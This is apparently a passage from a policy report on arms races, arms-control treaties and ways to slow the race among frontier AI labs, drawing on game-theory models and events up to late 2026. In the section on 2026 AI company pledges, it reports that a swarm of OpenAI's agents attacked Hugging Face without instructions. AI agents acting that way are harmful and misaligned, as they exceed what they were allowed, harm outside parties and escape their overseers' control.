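Richardson tested the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But as Smith points out, spending could have grown in the same way if each country had been responding to its own arms industry or to a third country. Most surveys of later research find little evidence that equations of this kind describe military spending reliably. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both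 countries became nuclear powers.

### The security dilemma

Richardson's *k* is a fixed number, but a country's reaction to new weapons depends on what the weapons can do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines when one state's attempt to protect itself makes others less safe. People can put bars on their windows without endangering their neighbors, but a navy that protects one country's shipping can usually threaten another's.

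Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, said that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. The Germans countered that in any quarrel the British navy could seize their trade and colonies.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

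| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Most dangerous. Even a peaceful state must threaten others to be safe. | The dilemma remains, but rivals can both be fairly secure. |
| **Forces look different** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but an attack may succeed. | Safest. States can protect themselves without alarming others. |

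A defensive advantage limits arms races partly by making a rival's forces cheaper to offset. Suppose states A and B each need to spend only 50 cents on defence to offset each extra dollar the other spends. If A spends another $100, B adds $50, A responds with $25, and the race soon stops. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.20 instead, the successive increases grow from $100 to $120 to $144. The relative cost of defence thus gives a military explanation for Richardson's stability condition.

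When striking first helps, a state that expects war can't safely wait to find out what its rival intends. In 1914 the continental powers believed that whoever moved first would gain a decisive advantage. Once the war began, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks Europe could have been in the safest of his four situations if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had.

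A state that can survive a rival's cheating on an arms agreement can also safely wait before building a weapon itself. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed about whether falling behind would be reversible. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, but supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

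Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual judgments about attack and defence. If each side can destroy the other's cities after being attacked, neither has much reason to attack. A system that protects cities would weaken this deterrent, so a rival may find it more threatening than another missile. Missiles on submarines are less threatening. In the 1970s they were probably too inaccurate to hit most military targets, and they were not the main means of attacking other submarines. One side could therefore build more of them without forcing the other to respond.

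Jervis considers two objections to this conclusion. Allies might take the larger arsenal as a sign of resolve, and a state with more missiles might use a few in a limited war. He answers that both dangers depend largely on what governments believe, and that the United States could reduce them by insisting that any nuclear war would get out of control.

### How a small suspicion can spread

Two governments that prefer restraint may still arm because neither is certain that the other prefers it too. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how even a very small doubt can lead both to arm.

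Two governments each decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost *c*, known only to itself, and gains *μ* if the other does not build. A government that doesn't build loses *d* if the other builds. Since *d* is larger than any possible cost, every government would build if it were sure its rival was building. A government whose cost is below *μ* would build whatever its rival did.

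Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, *μ* is 0.1 and *d* is 12. Only 1 percent of governments are then certain to build. But a government with a cost of 0.2 will also build, because it faces a 1 percent chance of losing 12. In general, a government that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* builds if its cost is below 0.1(1 − *p*) + 12*p*.

At first *p* is 1 percent, which makes 2.2 percent of governments want to build. When each government allows for that, the share rises to 3.6 percent, then to 5.3 percent. After 17 rounds of this reasoning, the share reaches 100 percent. Both governments build, even though each knows that the other is very unlikely to be hostile.

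The reasoning spreads because there are always governments with slightly higher costs that would then choose to build too. If 99 percent of governments had costs between 5 and 10, a 1 percent risk would not be enough to persuade any of them to build, and mutual restraint would be possible. Under Baliga and Sjöström's exact condition, building is the only equilibrium if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of governments with costs of *c* or less. The result also requires each side to be unsure of the other's cost. If everybody knew that one government's cost was above about 0.22 in the first example, both could hold back.

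### When talk can prevent an arms race

Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which talk makes restraint possible, even though a hostile government also wants its rival to believe in its good intentions. Each government sends a friendly or hostile message before deciding whether to build weapons. Governments with high building costs send friendly messages and mean them. Those with the lowest costs also send friendly messages but intend to build, while those in between send hostile ones.

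If both messages are friendly, only the insincere governments build weapons. If both are hostile, neither government builds, and if the messages differ, both do. A government in the middle accepts more arms races to be certain what its rival will do.

The hostile messages remove the middle group from the chain of suspicion. A high-cost government that receives a friendly message knows that its rival is either like itself or one of the few that intend to build. With the numbers above, Baliga and Sjöström's formulas imply that about 80 percent of governments are sincere, 15 percent insincere and 5 percent hostile in tone. Both sides refrain from building about 63 percent of the time, compared with never if they can't talk. If *μ* is 0.01, which means only one government in a thousand is certain to build, this rises to about 85 percent.

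In the first case, a sincere government that receives a friendly message still has a 16 percent chance of facing a rival that will build weapons. In other equilibria, governments ignore each other's messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk achieves nothing.

History has examples of all three kinds of government, though they are easier to tell apart in hindsight. Baliga and Sjöström describe Britain as sincere when Winston Churchill, then in charge of the navy, proposed a pause in shipbuilding for 1913, which Germany rejected. In 1935 Hitler agreed to keep his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but he did not intend to respect the treaty. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms-control agreements with it.

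### British and German battleships

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906. The battleship was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier ones that it made Britain's existing lead in battleships much less valuable. Germany began building similar ships, and in 1909 British politicians feared that it was secretly speeding up its programme. The navy asked for six new battleships, ministers who wanted to save money offered four, and the government eventually ordered eight. Churchill later acknowledged that the navy's gloomy forecasts for 1912 had not come true.

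Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers by August 1914 and Germany had 17, according to a commonly quoted count. Germany had spent heavily without overtaking Britain, and from 1912 it prioritized its army.

The two sides found it hard to stop because their targets were incompatible. Britain announced in 1912 that it would keep 60 percent more of these ships than Germany. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had aimed at a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. If Germany had 20 ships, Britain would want 32. Germany would then want 21, and Britain 34. Multiplying the two targets gives 1.6 × 2/3, or about 1.07, just above Richardson's limit of 1 for stability. In 1913 Tirpitz said he could accept ten German ships for every sixteen British ones, which lowered the product to exactly 1 and made the targets compatible.

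### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

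In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. Even that was too high. The Soviets had only about four missiles in operation, and the United States already had several times as many.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. He may have hoped to deter the United States without paying for a large force, but his boasts gave the Americans a reason to build more missiles.

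The United States kept building missiles after it learned that the Soviet lead it had feared in 1960 did not exist. By 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles. That year the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union had meanwhile begun a rapid expansion of its own, which the American build-up had probably helped to provoke. By 1972 it had overtaken the United States, with about 1,600 launchers in place or under construction.

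### The Manhattan Project

Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 to warn that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, were refugees from Nazi Europe who feared that Germany was ahead. The project cost about 2 billion dollars.

In 1942, German officials decided not to attempt an industrial-scale bomb programme because they did not expect it to produce a weapon in time for the war. For more than two years afterwards, the Americans raced to build a bomb before Germany, unaware that it had largely abandoned the effort. They found out only in November 1944, when an intelligence team in Strasbourg discovered German physicists' papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near building one.

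The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he heard that Germany had abandoned its effort to build an atomic bomb. Almost everybody else stayed. Rotblat later wrote that some of his colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

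In both cases, a mistaken belief helped build a programme that other motives could then keep going. Governments had paid for the factories, and officials had found new uses for the weapons. In 1942 the United States could still have decided how much to build, so correcting the belief then would probably have done more good than correcting it later. Secrecy made that difficult, since Germany had no wish to reassure its enemies. Even a well-informed American government might have continued, because a German programme could have restarted.

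### Do arms races lead to war?

Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported a much stronger connection between arms races and war. He examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

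Critics found serious problems with the study. Wallace had split each world war into several disputes between pairs of countries, so a few wars accounted for many of his cases. Other researchers could not reproduce his measure of an arms race. When Paul Diehl used different definitions in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data had no such build-up before them.

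Later researchers mostly take a position between these two. They find that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of hostility. There is some evidence that nuclear weapons reduce the danger.

It is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, mainly because states don't enter them at random. Suppose there are 20 hostile pairs of countries and 80 calm ones. Hostile pairs have an 80 percent chance of an arms race and a 50 percent chance of war. Calm pairs have a 10 percent chance of an arms race and a 5 percent chance of war. Suppose also that an arms race has no effect on the risk of war in either group. Even so, 35 percent of the pairs with arms races would go to war, compared with about 7 percent of the others.

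Studies that begin with disputes have another selection problem. If arms deter a state from starting a dispute, that dispute never appears in the data. The disputes that remain may be those in which deterrence was already failing, which would make arms races look more dangerous than they are. The studies could also understate the danger if arms races create disputes that would not otherwise have happened. The results therefore don't show how many wars a treaty limiting arms would prevent.

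### What the treaties limited

Rival states may want to limit arms to prevent war, to save money, or to avoid weapons that would leave them less time to think in a crisis. Several treaties have set such limits, with very different ways of checking compliance.

| Treaty | What it limited | How the parties checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | The size of battleships and aircraft carriers, and the total tonnage of each for five navies | Notices about new ships and ordinary intelligence, but no inspections | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 |
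| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | A complete ban on developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | Complaints to the UN Security Council, but no inspections | Still in force, despite secret Soviet violations |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Two missile-defence sites per side, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | Satellites, and a joint commission to discuss complaints | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
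| Interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I, 1972) | The number of launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and the same commission | Expired in 1977, though both sides continued to observe it |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspections, exchanges of data and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. A battleship takes years to build and is almost impossible to hide, so the governments did not need inspectors. They scrapped many ships, including some still under construction. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, and the navies soon competed to build them. Another treaty limited cruisers in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share and eventually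 left the treaty system.

SALT I left a similar gap. It limited launchers but not the warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Its successor, SALT II, would have limited missiles with several warheads. The two countries signed it in 1979, but the United States never ratified it and stopped observing its limits in 1986.

The ABM Treaty limited defences because, as Jervis explains, a side that could protect its cities might feel freer to attack. Violations were fairly easy to detect. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty ended when the United States openly used its right to withdraw so that it could build wider defences against countries such as North Korea.

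Satellites could do little to detect biological weapons programmes, because a laboratory that makes such weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

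Suspicion seems to have helped sustain this programme too. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later said that until he visited American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States was running its own secret programme. Inspections might have reassured him and exposed what his own side was doing. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

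### New START and its expiry

New START had the most thorough checks of these treaties. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile, which no satellite can do. The treaty also limited each side to 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not.

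The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, though the limits stayed in force well after that, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped exchanging the required data, but promised to keep to the limits. After that, each side had to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

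New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time in more than half a century. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Donald Trump did not take up the offer. American officials wanted an agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, also objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported.

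The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that both countries saw a need to start talks as soon as possible. Axios reported that negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman responded that any extension would have to be formal (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two sides were still not discussing the matter and quoted a source who saw no point in new Russian proposals.

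On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not agree to limit any weapons. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration useful but far from sufficient, and notes that the three countries already belong to a dialogue that has produced no tangible results on disarmament since 2010. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were not yet grounds for early disarmament talks among the three, according to *Рябков* (2026), a report from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

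China's main objection is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030, whereas the other two countries have roughly 4,000 each. China says they should reduce theirs first.

Richardson's equations suggest why a third country makes agreement harder. If two countries each have a fatigue coefficient of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.6, their race is stable because 0.6 is less than 1. If three such countries each react to both of the others, each country's reaction coefficients add up to 1.2, which is greater than 1, so the race is unstable. A limit that would satisfy the United States and Russia on their own may therefore fail if the United States also arms against China.

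The United States and Russia still carry out several older measures to reduce nuclear risks, including notifying each other of certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. The paper suggests that China could join a similar arrangement and perhaps later accept a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to exceed anyway. But it warns that such a limit could become unstable without formal verification.

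## Ways to slow or limit a technology race

New START capped the number of missiles the United States and Russia could each deploy. Governments, or the competitors themselves, can also slow a race by reducing the reward for finishing first, reducing the number of rivals, making developers pay for failures, or changing what rivals know about each other.

### A race between three AI labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares several of these methods in a model of three AI labs. Each lab starts with a system that can do the engineering work of machine learning and tries to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. It chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the value of all three. The labs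 also compete for a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's chance of winning it. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

When the three labs race, each spends half its computing power on capability research. They finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan compares this with a rule that requires every lab to spend the same share, set at the level that is best for the three together. That share is 0.06 percent. The same progress then takes 69 months, and the risk falls to 6 percent.

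The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted the value of a head start until racing labs would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow labs down if the scenario were right, not how fast real labs will go.

Cutting the research share by a factor of about 800 makes the race only about four times as long, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. After 69 months, a lab has nearly 3,000 times its initial computing power, and the 0.06 percent it devotes to research is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. Safety research continues at a steady rate throughout, and by Gan's formulas, the extra 51 months of it make the finished system about 80 times less dangerous to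 run.

### Why the labs go so fast

For a racing lab, finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 percent of its payoff because the payoff arrives sooner, and another 2.5 percent because the lab is more likely to win the prize. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts its own expected loss from a catastrophe by at least 2.75 percent of the payoff. Because the other two labs would lose just as much in a catastrophe and each lab ignores the others' losses, the delay must save the three labs about 8.3 percent in total before any one of them will wait. Under a common rule, no lab falls behind by waiting and the labs count the whole loss, so a total saving of 0.25 percent is enough.

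Gan also removes each cause of haste separately:

| | Saving needed to justify a month's delay | Research share | Time to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but count their rivals' losses | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

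Removing the reward for speed, when done first, achieves 91 percent of the common rule's reduction in risk. If the labs first count their rivals' losses, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the reward for speed then accounts for only the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The two figures average 65 percent. The order matters because the causes multiply each other's effects. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the loss responds three times as strongly to every other reason to hurry.

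The prize matters less when the technology is less dangerous. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, so the losses that labs ignore explain more of the gap than the prize does. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the labs spend more than half their computing power on research even without a prize for speed. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates don't assume a race at full speed.

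The results also depend on how much a head start matters. If it mattered half as much, racing labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95 percent of their computing power on research, the model's maximum, and the risk would be 81 percent. A slower technology changes the common rule less. If racing took 36 months instead of 18, the rule would lengthen that to 84 months.

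The model's most important assumption may be that safety research keeps producing results. If the labs learned nothing from it, extra months would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The model also leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and gains from better AI, so the labs' preferred pace need not be best for everyone else.

### Shrinking the first prize

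In Tullock's contest for a prize of 100, two rivals spend 25 each. If a contract requires the winner to give 40 to the public, each spends 15, because the winner keeps only 60. If the 40 goes to the loser instead, the gap between winning and losing shrinks to 20, and each spends only 5. Paying the loser therefore slows a race more than paying outsiders the same amount.

In Gan's model, the prize is worth three times what each lab would have anyway. If it were worth only as much as that, racing labs would cut their research share from 50 to about 8 percent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

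In 2020, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "windfall clause," under which AI companies would promise to donate part of any extremely large profits, measured as a share of the world's economic output. A company gives up little by signing, since it will probably never earn so much. For the same reason, the clause would hardly slow a company racing for ordinary profits.

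Prize-sharing works only if rivals can divide the prize and trust the winner to share it. Military power and prestige are harder to divide than money. A winner may also change the terms before it has to share. In 2019 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any further profits going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

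### Reducing the number of rivals

A merger removes a competitor that might otherwise take the prize. Gan's formulas imply that a single lab would develop at the pace of the common rule, because it would have no competitor to overtake and would bear the whole loss. Mergers that leave more than one lab can have much less effect. Going from five labs to four does not change the risk in the model, because the labs develop at maximum speed in both cases. Going from four to three lowers the risk from 81 to 75 percent, and going from three to two lowers it to 53 percent.

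These figures probably overstate the benefit of a merger. In Gan's model, each lab's computing power stays the same when the number of labs changes. Two real labs that merged would pool their computers and could use them to go faster.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and help it instead, if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met those conditions. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI went further and suggested that major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join. A joint project needs to include every serious competitor, since an outsider could keep the race going. A successful joint project would also put the technology under one organisation's control, which people who worry about the winner's power want to avoid.

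### Limiting speed

A cap on speed slows all the competitors, so nobody falls behind by obeying it. A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the cap achieves. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the other two labs.

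When one of three labs begins to slow down, its rivals may not slow down even modestly. Gan finds that they would speed up slightly if the prize were smaller.

A short delay that binds everybody can reduce risk more than one lab's permanent restraint. Even if the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk falls to 47 percent. Competitors are more likely to accept a delay of one year than of four, so a cap is more practical than it seems from the 69-month figure.

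Under a moratorium, all developers stop for a time. They can use the pause for safety research, but they may also keep buying computers and advance faster when it ends. A cap or moratorium must limit something inspectors can measure, and rivals may still compete in whatever it doesn't limit. For example, when the United States and the Soviet Union had a limited number of missiles, they added more warheads to them.

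AI companies don't agree on what to measure when setting limits. In 2023, OpenAI suggested that developers could limit the yearly growth in AI capability, under an international authority with the power to inspect. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better tools or further training can make a model more useful but may barely change its perplexity, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

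### Making developers pay for failures

Liability gives a developer a reason to count other people's losses. If Gan's labs counted all of their rivals' losses, the risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent. It would remain far above the 6 percent achieved by the common rule, because speed would still help a lab win the prize.

Liability also works only if victims can prove who caused the harm. Tan proposes that developers pay in advance. This would avoid relying on courts and solvent developers after a disaster, but it would require a regulator that can estimate the danger and collect the money.

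Governments may also limit liability when they want the technology. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident. To speed up the industry, Congress limited the companies' liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Full liability might have slowed the industry a great deal.

### Inspecting rivals and sharing findings

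Inspection can support a speed limit by showing each competitor that the others are obeying it. Inspectors must discover cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Fudenberg and Koh's results on hidden capability show how delays in detection can lead competitors to abandon restraint.

Safety audits alone do not slow a race. Suppose audits persuade each of Gan's labs to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent. Development is now less dangerous at any given speed, so the labs go faster, raising the share used for research from 50 to 75 percent and leaving none to serve customers. The risk falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also limited research.

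Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If the research produced results 25 percent faster and the labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Audits can still be worthwhile, since the risk is lower in both cases.

Gan finds that openness can slow a race as much as the common rule does. If every lab published each advance immediately, no lab could get ahead by doing more research. The extra research would also bring the danger closer for everybody, including the lab doing it, so no lab would have a reason to go faster than the common rule allows.

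This appears to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. But a team that receives its rival's findings has already caught up, whereas a team that only learns it is slightly behind still has a gap to close and now knows how many precautions it must skip to close it.

However, closing the gap between competitors isn't enough to make a race safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two equally capable and hostile teams that know they are equal take no precautions, because either could win by being slightly more careless. In Gan's version of openness, no lab can get ahead by acting alone. Publishing therefore slows a race only if it covers everything that could decide the winner. If labs shared their research but could still win customers by skipping tests and releasing first, openness might close the gap between them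 and make the race more dangerous.

In practice, publication would also fall short of Gan's ideal. Labs could delay it or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the labs published. Any finding that made an attack easier would reach attackers too.

### Two cases of restraint in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from cancer-causing viruses. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease if they escaped.

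Scientists seem to have observed the pause, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. For some experiments, researchers would have to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers seemed smaller.

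The pause was short and covered only some experiments. Leading researchers in the field had called for it, and most of the researchers affected depended on the goodwill of a few funders and journals. The reward for being first was mainly scientific credit.

Restraint became harder as the potential rewards grew. By 1977 several teams were racing to clone the gene for insulin, which promised both scientific fame and a valuable drug. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid, a ring of bacterial DNA, before the National Institutes of Health had certified it as safe. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified plasmid.

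Biologists have more recently called for restraint on mirror-image bacteria. The molecules of life have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect them. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows it would be safe, and that funders make clear they won't support attempts to do so. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards creating mirror life.

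Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. Chemists can make useful mirror molecules, including possible drugs, without one, so the first person to create one would gain little besides fame. Researchers still disagree about whether to restrict earlier steps, such as building a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Restricting those steps would prevent more useful research than restricting only the bacterium.

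A small prize also makes restraint easier to enforce. If the prize were 4 in the earlier example of two developers who share a loss, a developer would gain only 1 by building when its rival was already building. A penalty slightly larger than that, perhaps the loss of a research grant, would deter it.

### Pledges and pauses by AI companies in 2026

AI companies have much more to lose by waiting. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that Anthropic thought it would lose too much by pausing unless it was well ahead.

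In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

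Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would have the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments.
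- **Coordination between democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which it could introduce on its own. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

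OpenAI stopped some work on its own. It suspended part of its training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The company said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

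On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to set up internal safety controls, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It may improve safety, but it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so in Gan's model each lab has as much reason to race as before.

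### The statements of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and include broader measures to pace development. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

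Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

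The delay may have hurt Anthropic less than this suggests. In Gan's contest, a lab that finishes six weeks after two rivals who finish together has a 31 percent chance of winning the prize instead of 33 percent. Nobody has measured the value of a head start in the real industry, but if Gan's figure is roughly right, a company's willingness to wait six weeks is weak evidence that it would wait a year.

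Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original and new dates. But in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement there could have legal consequences, so the prospectus is better evidence than the essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, although index funds had another reason to buy them that day.

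Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The rule exempts safety, security and alignment research, and techtrenches.dev objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading lab to wait 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished a frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would cover about 12 percent of its time and a 60- to 90-day wait about half to three-quarters. During either wait, the lab could keep working with its older models.

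Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own statement the same day. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the system. OpenAI also began publishing its models' perplexity over time, despite the commercial value of that information, to help establish a shared measure of progress.

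OpenAI ends the statement by promising that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, but it doesn't say what evidence would make it stop. Amodei likewise says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Each company would decide for itself whether to stop, and stopping would mean losing the race.

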